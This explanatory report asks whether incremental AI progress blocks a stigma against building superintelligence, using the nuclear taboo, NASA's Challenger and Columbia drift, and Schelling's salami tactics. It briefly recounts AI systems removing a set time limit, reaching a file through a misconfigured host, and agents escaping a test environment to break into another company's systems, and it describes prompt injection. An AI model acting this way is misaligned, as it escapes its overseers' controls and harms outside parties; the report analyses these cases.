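# Does gradual AI progress prevent a stigma from forming? Incremental normalization and its limits

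## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Incremental normalization happens when people come to accept each small step and then judge the next one against it. The idea comes up in debates about whether a stigma can form against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some opponents of superintelligence want the public to regard attempts to build it with the revulsion that now surrounds the use of nuclear weapons. Others doubt that such revulsion can form. They argue that AI systems improve a little at a time, that each new model looks much like the last, and that developers never do anything that looks like a transgression.

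Stigma is shared moral disapproval of an act and of those who do it, which lowers their standing. A taboo is a prohibition so widely held that people hardly consider breaking it. A baseline is what people treat as normal and judge a new step against. A bright line is a limit that everyone can recognize and can see someone cross, such as the one against any use of a nuclear weapon. The doubters hold that AI has no bright line and that its baseline keeps moving. People have met long runs of small steps before, in rocket engineering, territorial disputes, embryo research and a slowly warming climate, and these cases offer evidence about this claim.

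### How the nuclear taboo arose

The political scientist Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition against using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that such use is wrong, as distinct from the record of non-use since 1945, which might have other causes. Like a typical taboo, it concerns something dangerous, and people expect awful consequences if anyone violates it. It is unusual, though, because no general legal ban binds the nuclear powers, and they may own the weapons and plan to fight with them. Tannenwald also calls the prohibition a "bright line" norm, because whoever crosses from non-use to use immediately enters a different world.

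The stigma against nuclear weapons did not exist in 1945. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and most US leaders saw little break with the strategic bombing they had already ordered. The death tolls help to explain why. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, while the Hiroshima bomb immediately killed an estimated 70,000 to 80,000, so by that measure the atomic bomb was not an escalation. The standard example of a weapon that people refused to normalize therefore began as another increment in a bombing campaign.

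People created the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons later. President Truman put the bombs under a civilian agency in 1946 and kept the decision to use them for himself. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined a new category, weapons of mass destruction, that included atomic weapons. Hydrogen bomb tests in 1954 and 1955 spread radioactive fallout, and a protest movement across North America, Western Europe and Japan taught the public to see the bomb as closer to poison gas than to a large explosive. From the mid-1950s, US polls showed majorities against using nuclear weapons first.

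The US government fought this development. Small "tactical" warheads were becoming available, and in October 1953 the Eisenhower administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as usable like other munitions. That month Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the administration must somehow "remove the taboo". For about five years he argued in public that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false and that the new warheads merely continued a long trend towards greater destructive power. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept nuclear use as soon as people could obtain the weapons. These men were predicting incremental normalization, and a US government public relations effort supported them. By the end of the decade, as Tannenwald shows, Eisenhower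 and Dulles had conceded that people still thought even the small nuclear weapons were different from conventional ones.

The campaign failed partly because a nuclear explosion of any size is a discrete and recognizable act, so opponents could condemn all of them without arguing about yields. Later officials and activists understood how important it was to keep nuclear explosions distinct from conventional ones. The United States gave up its programme of "peaceful" nuclear explosions for industrial purposes in 1974, partly because they would have made the world used to seeing such explosions. Protesters stopped the neutron bomb in 1977–78 because it threatened to blur the line between nuclear and conventional war, even though it was hardly crueller than the warheads already in the arsenal.

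Still, a recognizable act helped the nuclear taboo form but did not guarantee it. Tannenwald insists that such lines are not natural, and she allows that if Eisenhower had been in office before Truman, the taboo might have developed differently or never appeared. Nuclear weapons also spread slowly from country to country, which gave the taboo time to become established. A comparable effort on AI would have to establish a taboo while the technology was already in general use.

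### Taboo or prudence

Some scholars think that the word "taboo" overstates the role of morality. Scott Sagan of Stanford University prefers to speak of a tradition of non-use, which leaders maintain out of prudence because they fear retaliation and fear setting a precedent that others will follow. Tannenwald accepts that superpower self-interest did much to strengthen the taboo once each side could destroy the other. But she replies that the stalemate became a factor only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had emerged, and that leaders themselves described the constraint as a moral one. Dulles's account is good evidence for this because he wanted to get rid of the constraint.

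Survey experiments favour Sagan, at least for the American public. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these offered a better chance of destroying an important target. Those who opposed use seemed mainly to fear that other states would later use the weapons against the United States or its allies. In 2025 Sagan and Valentino tested hawkish messages against dovish ones. According to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, published by CISAC, the Stanford research centre that Sagan co-directs, the warning that nuclear use would set a precedent kept lowering support even after respondents read counterarguments. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

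Ordinary polls give different results. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, report a January 2025 survey of 802 Italians in which 81 percent agreed that nuclear weapons are fundamentally different from conventional ones and that their use is always wrong. The question offered only two statements, so respondents who thought the weapons were different but their use occasionally justified could not say so. Battistelli and Farruggia suggest that a general question elicits a detached opinion, while a mock news story about terrorists preparing a chemical attack elicits an attitude under pressure. That is plausible, but it gives little reassurance that the taboo will hold in a crisis, when leaders and publics will be under pressure too.

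The two explanations also overlap. Larkin and Goddard (2025) point out in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* that even a purely self-interested leader faces consequences for doing what others consider illegitimate. Which explanation is right may not matter much for the argument about AI. Fear of precedent depends on a recognizable act as much as moral revulsion does, because a precedent is something that others can identify and copy. If AI development never produces such an act, there is as little basis for prudential restraint as for moral restraint.

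### The argument about AI

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the case in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten. Around 2010, he recalls, it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users, act in ways its makers did not want, and edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done some version of each. A system from the Japanese startup Sakana, built to write computer science papers, removed the time limit its makers had set. OpenAI's o1 model, asked to hack into a file that the testers had accidentally made unreachable, reached it through a misconfigured part of the host computer.

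Both incidents had mundane explanations. Sakana's coding tool corrected any error it met, and running out of time counted as an error. The testers of o1 had told the model to hack and then left a system unsecured. Alexander thinks these explanations were right, but he is troubled that each feared milestone looks ordinary once it arrives, so that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". He presents this as a possibility he cannot rule out, and adds that it makes a red line hard to draw.

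Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI capability grows in small steps.
2. People judge each step by how far it departs from recent practice.
3. Once a step has become routine, it is part of recent practice.
4. Therefore no step departs far enough from recent practice to draw condemnation.

The conclusion that no stigma can form also assumes that stigma begins when people condemn a particular step. The nuclear case only partly supports this assumption. The largest protests of the 1950s and early 1960s were about fallout from testing, a harm that built up over many explosions.

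The claim that capability grows in small steps is less secure than it sounds, because it depends on what one measures. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical system that gains one IQ point a day. Its intelligence rises smoothly, yet it goes from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them in a fairly short period. This is a thought experiment, and no one knows how short that period would be. But most people respond to what a system does to them or for them, and that can change abruptly while the scores that engineers track rise steadily.

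The theory of social norms supports the claim that people judge by recent practice. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A norm exists where a convention of approving or disapproving encourages some behaviour among people at large, so disapproval also depends on precedent. If nobody objected to the last model, not objecting is the established response, and a lone objector to the next one looks odd. The theory also covers explicit norms, which people state in words as rules or laws. These do not change automatically when practice does; someone has to reinterpret, ignore or rewrite them.

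In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that routine steps become the new standard. Each generation of AI systems that companies deploy without catastrophe, they argue, widens the implicit safety baseline for the next and makes stricter standards harder to defend. Their evidence is mainly historical analogy. They chose three well-documented technological disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends badly. The comparison makes it plausible that AI companies have drifted in the same way, but doesn't establish that they have.

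### Drift, slicing and who gets used to it

A series of small steps can be planned or unplanned. Barkett and colleagues describe unplanned drift using the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance", in which an organization comes to treat a departure from its own safety standard as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. This can happen without anyone intending harm or even suspecting that the risk is rising. In salami tactics, someone deliberately pursues a large aim through steps each too small to provoke a response. The strategist Thomas Schelling analysed this tactic in his work on thresholds. Real cases can mix the two, and Battistelli and Farruggia call the present erosion of the nuclear taboo partly spontaneous and partly deliberate.

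The difference between a plan and gradual drift matters for stigma because critics can condemn a plan. Once they expose it, people see the small steps as parts of one large change that someone intended. If the change happened through drift, nobody planned the whole, and an investigator looking for a guilty decision may find only a series of reasonable ones.

It also matters who has become used to a technology. Between 1953 and 1960 the US armed services steadily worked nuclear weapons into their doctrine, and NATO commanders received authority to plan on using them promptly. During the same years the public was turning against first use, and this stigma eventually constrained the military. Evidence that AI engineers have grown comfortable with some behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how voters see it, because voters did not experience the intermediate steps.

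### A simple model

The simple arithmetic model below helps show what must be true for the argument to hold. The model is this report's own illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose that a judge, who might be an engineer, a regulator or a voter, compares the current capability of AI with a baseline. Call the gap between them *d*. The judge reacts when *d* exceeds a limit *L*. Each new model raises capability by *g*, and after each step the baseline moves up and closes a share *a* of the gap. What remains is (1 − *a*)*d*, to which the next model adds *g*:

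next gap = (1 − *a*)*d* + *g*

The gap stops changing when *d* = (1 − *a*)*d* + *g*, which gives *d* = *g*/*a*. If *g* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *L* = 3, a gap that starts at zero grows to 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2 but never reaching *L*. After a thousand models, capability is a thousand units above its starting point, the baseline is about two units behind, and the judge has never objected. This is the doubters' argument, and it is valid given its assumptions.

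The model assumes that everyone measures steps on the same scale. The history of the atomic bomb is a reason to be wary of this assumption, since the bomb was ordinary in deaths per raid but its radiation had no precedent in war. Campaigners can turn a small step into a large one after the fact by persuading people to change the scale. Even with a fixed scale, the model's result that everyone stays silent can fail in three ways.

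A sudden jump can make the judge react, but only briefly. Suppose the gap has settled at 2 and the next model brings a step of 3 instead of 1. The baseline has closed half the old gap, leaving 1, so the new gap is 4, which exceeds the limit of 3. With these numbers, any step larger than 2 would exceed it. If ordinary steps of 1 resume, the gap falls to 3 with the next model, which is back within the limit, and to 2.5 with the one after, so anyone who hopes to turn the shock into a law has very little time.

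**Acceleration.** Suppose that every step grows permanently from 1 to 1.6. The gap now approaches 1.6/0.5 = 3.2. It rises from 2 to 2.6, then 2.9, then 3.05, and the judge reacts at the third of these faster steps, even though all three are the same size. In general, a steady pace provokes a reaction when *g* is greater than *a* times *L*, here 1.5. Slow habituation has the same effect as fast progress. If a judge closes only a quarter of the gap each time, the gap approaches 4 even with steps of 1. Infrequent attention also has this effect. Someone who looks at every third model, and whose baseline moves only on looking, sees steps of 3 and gaps of 3 and then 4.5. A newspaper reader can therefore react to a series of releases that provokes no reaction in an engineer who follows each one.

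**A cumulative threshold.** If the judge's baseline never moves (*a* = 0), steps of 1 produce gaps of 1, 2, 3 and then 4, and the reaction comes at the fourth step. That step is the same size as the earlier ones and triggers the reaction only because of the total. Astral Codex Ten describes something like this in judgments of machine intelligence, where a single advance taken alone feels like a cheap trick, but many advances together make the people who keep dismissing them look as if they are moving the goalposts. Judging this way requires keeping track of the starting point, whether through a law, a company's written limit, a running tally of harms or a long memory. A bright line relies on the same fixed reference and has the advantage that everyone knows the limit in advance.

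## How NASA came to accept a known fault before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals in a joint of one of the two solid rocket boosters. Engineers had been finding damage on such seals since 1981. NASA had the kind of fixed reference that a cumulative threshold needs, because it had written safety requirements and its engineers inspected the seals after flights. Its staff still came to accept damage that nobody had planned for, and later accepted more damage.

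The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, reconstructed the history of the seals in its 1986 report. Diane Vaughan then studied the same records for most of a decade, work she retraces in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). She largely agrees with the commission about what happened on each flight but disagrees about why NASA kept launching.

### What the seals were supposed to do

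Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint between cases, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected the pressure at ignition to compress the air behind the putty and push the primary ring into the gap. The secondary ring was meant to seal the joint if the primary failed.

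Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings at all, and the design assumed it would not. The written rule was broader, as a 1977 NASA requirements document required most shuttle systems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still succeed after a failure in the system.

When engineers pressurized a case with water that same year, the metal faces of the joint bent apart instead of together, by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch, which loosened the squeeze on the rings. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, who worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA in charge of the boosters, recommended a redesign. In a memo he drafted in January 1979, he warned that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal completely. NASA specialists decided that larger rings and thicker shims (thin metal spacers)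 made the joint safe enough, and a review committee approved the motor in September 1980.

### What NASA accepted, flight by flight

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. Thiokol blamed small holes in the putty, which focused the gas into a jet, and began testing better ways to apply the putty. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. NASA kept flying with a kind of damage the design was not meant to allow, on the grounds that engineers had found a cause and were working on a fix.

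In December 1982, Marshall's managers changed the joint's classification from "Criticality 1R" (R for redundancy) to "Criticality 1", which meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. New tests had convinced them that the secondary ring was not a dependable backup after the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum pressure. The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, so NASA headquarters signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. To justify the waiver, NASA cited successful tests and the good record of the Titan rocket, which had only one O-ring per joint. Several managers later told the Presidential Commission that they had still counted on the secondary ring except when the parts fitted unusually badly. Neither the new classification nor the waiver mentioned that exception.

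In February 1984, the tenth flight came back with erosion in two joints. This time engineers calculated that a gas jet could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, which left a margin of about 5 percent. On that basis, Marshall recorded that the damage was no obstacle to future launches, and officials at the top-level review approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur. NASA had gone from expecting no damage to allowing a certain amount, and damage within that limit now seemed to show that the engineers understood the joint.

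NASA was also making the erosion more common. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by forcing air between the rings, and had raised the pressure in stages so that the putty could not hide a faulty seal. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. At the lower pressures, inspectors had found one damaged field joint (a joint between two cases) in nine flights. At 200 pounds per square inch, they found damage or escaping gas in field joints on more than half the missions. Managers at both organizations knew this, but they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

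The next warning came in January 1985, when a shuttle launched with its seals at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and a secondary ring showed heat damage for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, found the grease between the rings blackened like coal. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely and that the next flight might have them too, but that the condition, though "not desirable", was "acceptable". By the time an 18-page analysis reached headquarters, it had been cut to a single chart. The chart left out temperature and justified the risk partly by redundancy, which NASA had formally stopped claiming two years before.

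On a flight in April 1985, the primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, almost twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring held, though it too had eroded. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a "launch constraint", a formal notice that a problem needed attention before each flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that a leak test at the old, lower pressure had missed a bad ring and that the higher-pressure test would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Commission, later asked him why he had not doubted the erosion calculation for the field joints after it failed for the nozzle joint. Mulloy replied that technicians were already testing the field joints at the higher pressure.

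By then some of Thiokol's own engineers were alarmed. On 31 July Boisjoly warned his management that the same failure in a field joint could kill a crew. In August NASA headquarters received a full history of the erosion, along with advice that it was safe to keep flying. In October Boisjoly's colleague Robert Ebeling opened a memo with "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in NASA's tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still trying to solve it. When Rogers asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why he had written the request, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA staff then marked the problem closed by mistake, and Mulloy said this was why the constraint never came up in the reviews for Challenger.

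The 0.053 inches of erosion found in 1981 remained the deepest on any primary ring in a field joint of a recovered booster. But the damage changed in frequency and kind, as gas began to leak past rings that had previously sealed. Anyone who tracked only depth in those joints would have seen no worsening trend, so NASA's choice of measurement helped determine whether a new flight looked different from the last.

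### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol had tested how well the rubber O-rings sprang back when the metal moved away from them. At 100°F a ring kept contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

That evening Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that they opposed a launch with the seals below 53°F. Even this objection relied on precedent, since 53°F was the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, which had also produced some of the worst leaks. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, Mulloy said that the data did not change the existing case for flying. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Another participant pointed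 out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly could not quantify his concerns.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Senior vice president Jerry Mason told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers reversed the recommendation against launching. A contractor normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but Lund testified that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready," which his engineers could not do.

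Thiokol's engineers might have made a stronger case against the launch with data they already had. The managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with seal damage and saw no pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have shown damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but only three incidents in the twenty launches at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the engineers' objections, the launch constraint or its six waivers.

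### How rule-following people drifted

Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance from this history. She found a recurring cycle in the records. Engineers noticed damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable. When the shuttle returned safely, their judgment became the precedent for the next decision. Managers and engineers usually agreed, and some of the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared earlier analyses that supported flying.

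Budget cuts and a crowded launch schedule pushed these judgments toward accepting the fault. The government had funded the shuttle on the promise of efficiency, and engineers were used to balancing safety against cost. One manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes, because a failed parachute meant an expensive booster lost at sea, while eroded rings had no serious economic consequences.

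The warnings were also hard to interpret as they arrived. A damaged flight might be followed by several clean ones, which suggested that a repair had worked, and once damage became frequent it seemed routine. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem. She argues that everyone concerned knew about the erosion, but the people responsible for oversight depended on the project engineers to tell them what it meant. As reviews moved from the lowest level to the top, thick packets of charts and a day of argument shrank to two pages and ten minutes.

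Safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than NASA took them to be. Suppose, for illustration, that every launch carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster. The chance of 24 safe launches in a row, the shuttle's record before Challenger's final launch, would be (24/25)²⁴, or about 38 percent. A dangerous vehicle could therefore well have a perfect record, and that record was even weaker evidence that a launch in colder weather than any before would be safe.

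### Mistake or gamble

The Presidential Commission was harsher, concluding that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan at first took the same view, recalling in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the official report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers".

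Vaughan changed her mind after learning NASA's procedures. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for every part of the shuttle, under a process NASA had written down before the first flight. A waiver was a signed exception that followed an extra review, though the commissioners had taken it to mean that Mulloy was ignoring a rule. She also found that the Commission had heard testimony from the seven working engineers who opposed the launch at the teleconference but not from the other eight who took part. She concluded that the disaster came from mistakes by people who were following their organization's rules.

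That goes slightly too far, because NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and Marshall did not report this one. Vaughan also accuses the Commission of misquoting Ray's 1977 memo. She says the Commission claimed that he called the design unacceptable, when he had written that making "no change" was unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the history of the seals quotes those words correctly, and Ray's 1979 draft did call Thiokol's view of the joint "completely unacceptable".

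Vaughan has the better case on the main question. A gambler knows the odds are bad, and there is little sign that Mulloy or Lund thought they were. Feynman's own complaint fits her account quite well. He objected to people treating each safe flight as a reason to think the next one less risky, and people can make that error sincerely.

Boisjoly disliked her explanation for another reason. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her after reading the manuscript. His own conduct partly supports his objection. He had accepted the seals for years, until the damage of 1985 persuaded him to stop. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors, though he admitted that he had not told the right people. Some insiders still became alarmed after years of exposure to the fault, but they could not stop the launch.

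### Columbia and the return of drift

On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke apart during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Foam had been striking shuttles for years, and engineers had come to believe the vehicle could tolerate it. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager said "We were comfortable with it" as he held up a similar piece of foam and discounted it as the cause.

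After Challenger, NASA transferred or retired the managers it held responsible, reviewed its list of critical parts and created a headquarters safety office. Vaughan's *System Effects* traces how these reforms weakened. The new office never received the direct authority that the Commission had asked for, and safety staff at the centres still depended on money from the activities they were supposed to check. Budget cuts then reduced their numbers. Work on the International Space Station brought back deadline pressure, and each safe flight strengthened the old belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle.

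Different people made a similar series of decisions before the Columbia accident, which is evidence against blaming the Challenger accident on a few reckless managers. Vaughan had warned in her 1996 book that NASA's renewed budget troubles were recreating the conditions for a disaster. Columbia's official investigators adopted much of her theory, but they were not an independent check on it, because Vaughan worked for their board and wrote a chapter of its report.

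This history matters to the argument about stigma because a disaster can reset what people accept as normal, but the effect may not last. NASA's alarm in 1986 was genuine, yet within 17 years its staff had become used to a different fault. Such drift is not inevitable in dangerous work. Vaughan (2024) lists air traffic control as her "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right.

### Applying the idea to AI companies

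Barkett and colleagues compare Challenger with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms and argue that all four now operate in AI companies. The first three are production pressure, false assurance from past success and structural secrecy, which come largely from Vaughan. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. Their main example is Boeing, whose employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to supervise.

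| Mechanism | Evidence from AI development | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition among a few leading companies and between the United States and China | The pressure is plain, but its effect on particular safety decisions is harder to show |
| False assurance from past success | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as signs of safety | Close to NASA's reasoning, though companies also run tests designed to find dangers |
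| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers have resigned and complained that products came first | Shows conflict inside companies, but the complaints became public |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write, run and enforce their own safety policies | The clearest parallel, although AI never had a strong outside regulator to erode |

Barkett and colleagues also cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that the danger is real, but it would be evidence of normalization only if OpenAI then treated such escapes as tolerable.

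They acknowledge this gap, writing that the evidence is consistent with drift "but consistency is not proof", because companies that were learning under difficult conditions might also lose staff and revise their policies. They propose using the direction of those revisions to distinguish drift from learning. They concede that AI companies are much more aware of such risks than NASA was, and that engineers can measure an eroded O-ring far more easily than a flaw in an AI system. They say the full evidence for normalization becomes available only after a disaster.

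*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) gives a more concrete example from security. It discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger about products that let a language model take consequential actions. Such a model may read a web page or email containing an attacker's hidden instructions and obey them, an attack called prompt injection. Rehberger argues that companies know models are unreliable in this way, but become less careful or drop human checks altogether because most of the time nothing goes wrong, mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

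Releasing AI products that are vulnerable to prompt injection is closer to the NASA case than most AI examples are, because software engineers already had a rule against trusting input from strangers, and these products break it. Past success is also weaker evidence of safety here than it was at NASA, because attackers look for weak points and may wait until a product is widely used and worth attacking. Willison worries that nobody will care until prompt injection causes serious economic harm that makes headlines.

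Elsewhere in AI, there is often no agreed rule to break. Companies began releasing models before anyone had settled how much autonomy the models should have or how often they could acceptably deceive users. Barkett and colleagues think this makes matters worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. The lack of a rule also weakens the comparison with NASA, because a practice is deviant only if it breaks a norm. NASA's written rules did not prevent the drift, but they forced people to sign a waiver and record a constraint, and outsiders later used those documents to see how far the agency had moved. An AI company that loosens an unwritten expectation leaves no such record. The comparison is closer where companies have written down limits on what their models may do.

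Vaughan's theory is also about people inside an organization, and outsiders reacted to Challenger very differently. In recordings of the hearings, Vaughan saw the commissioners, who had not lived through the earlier flights, move from friendly cooperation to disbelief and outrage once they learned of the teleconference. But they were angry at NASA's managers and procedures, and the United States kept flying shuttles.

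The public is somewhere between these two groups on AI. People who use chatbots every day see many of the small improvements and may get used to them, as NASA's engineers got used to erosion. But they see very little of what companies tolerate during testing, and suddenly learning about it could still shock them.

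## Salami tactics, the nuclear threshold and Iran's uranium enrichment

Salami tactics are deliberate, whereas nobody at NASA wanted the O-rings to erode. The strategist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of these tactics in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and he also explained why a few limits resist them.

### How small steps get past a commitment

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of that book, Schelling credits salami tactics to children. A child told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with only his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, since that gets no more of him wet. Then he wades about at the same depth, goes a little deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

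Parents may tell a child to stay out of the water without saying how wet the child can get. Schelling thought that most commitments between states have the same weakness, because no government can define in advance every act it will resist. No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border. Some trespassing therefore goes unanswered, and neither side knows exactly how much. An intruder can test the limit by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident. If it doesn't, it has a precedent and does the same thing again on a larger scale.

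Slantchev's lecture *Credible Commitments* illustrates salami tactics with a hypothetical Soviet takeover of West Berlin during the Cold War. After some border clashes, the Soviets send in a division to keep things calm. Then they close the corridor to West Berlin, citing the need to protect sovereignty. When the city runs short of supplies, the East Germans offer to provide them. At each stage Western leaders have to decide whether this is an invasion, and they lose the city before they have decided.

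Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, modelled the defender's choice. A rational defender accepts a loss when retaliating would cost more than the present and future influence it expects to save. A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *v* be the value of the slice just lost, *F* the value of what the defender expects to lose later if it does nothing, *p* the chance that retaliation would save both, and *c* the cost of retaliating. The defender fights when

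*p*(*v* + *F*) > *c*

Suppose *v* = 10, *F* = 20, *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 30. Fighting would save 15 on average but lose 30, so the defender lets the slice go. If the defender becomes convinced that the intruder wants everything, and *F* rises to 90, fighting would save 50 on average, so the defender fights. The defender also fights if *F* stays at 20 but *c* falls to 10. In both cases the slice is as small as before. Unlike the judge in the earlier model, who compared each step with a baseline, this defender considers where the steps are leading.

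Schelling thought salami tactics could fail. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba bit by bit until the United States reacted, and the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response. He suggested that a country that cannot defend every detail of its commitments might benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, because an intruder then cannot be sure that any step is small enough to avoid a response.

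### Why "none" is a limit and "only a few" is not

Schelling (1980) argued in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a limit in war has to stand out from the alternatives. Enemies can rarely negotiate the rules in detail, so each has to guess what the other will treat as the limit. He was responding to military planners who argued that a small nuclear weapon was just another form of artillery. He accepted that the physical difference was shrinking, but replied that the planners had misunderstood where limits in war come from.

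Schelling proposed a test in which several people separately write out a restriction on nuclear weapons, based on any size, target, number or circumstance they like, and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-none limits would match one another, while those who chose a particular tonnage or distance would match few others or none. He admitted that the test would not prove which limits hold in a war.

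A later chapter of *Arms and Influence*, which the blog Isegoria excerpted in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), explains the problem with a partial limit on nuclear weapons. If each side may use ten, there is no clear reason to forbid an eleventh. If each side may use them only against troops in the field, it is unclear how near to a village is too near, and if only in desperation, how desperate a side must be. Each permitted use makes a slightly different one seem reasonable. The rule "no nuclear weapons" avoids these questions because it permits no use at all.

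A limit of this kind does not need to mark an important physical difference. During the Korean War the United States did not bomb air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese raids came from North Korea. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalls that Chinese aircraft from Manchuria complied by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. The rule had authority because both sides expected it to hold. For the same reason, Schelling thought, a single use of nuclear weapons in a limited war might destroy most of the inhibition against using them in the next one.

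Someone who dislikes an all-or-none limit can wear it away by breaching it where the breach seems harmless, so that it is weaker when it matters. Schelling's lecture cites evidence that Dulles and Radford, the officials who wanted nuclear weapons treated as ordinary munitions, saw the siege of Dien Bien Phu in Indochina partly as a chance to make using them acceptable. In the 1970s, engineers proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts dismiss the idea unanimously and without argument. They were guarding against a different kind of salami tactics, in which explosions are proposed for increasingly innocent purposes and their size hardly matters.

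Restraint can also build up in small steps. In 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling took this to mean that the record of non-use had become a reason not to break it, and every further year added to that record. He believed that by the 1980s nobody even considered that the Soviet Union might use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. So if people accept whatever has become routine, a taboo benefits once abstaining is the routine. Opponents of superintelligence have no such record to build on while companies keep releasing stronger models.

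### When slicing succeeds

States have gained a lot of territory by fait accompli, in which one side changes the situation without the other's consent and the other must accept the change or try to reverse it. Maass cites the political scientist Dan Altman, who found that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by making a coercive threat. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), Altman's book *Taking Territory* shows that large conquests have waned since 1945 but small seizures have continued. Governments now more often seize a small region and try to avoid a war, whereas they once started a war and then occupied large areas.

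This fits the idea that people condemn a conspicuous act and tolerate lesser versions of it. But the nine-to-one figure compares two ways of winning territory. It doesn't measure how often attempts failed or how many of the seizures belonged to a series.

Maass identifies five conditions that make slicing attractive: retaliating would do the rival serious harm, the rival would find the change hard to reverse, the step takes little from the slicer, the rival does not much fear further steps, and the slicer expects the first gain to open the way to more. The last two conflict, because a slicer who hopes to continue has to persuade the rival that it will stop, and each new slice makes this less believable. Maass warns that frequent or brazen steps are likely to reveal larger aims.

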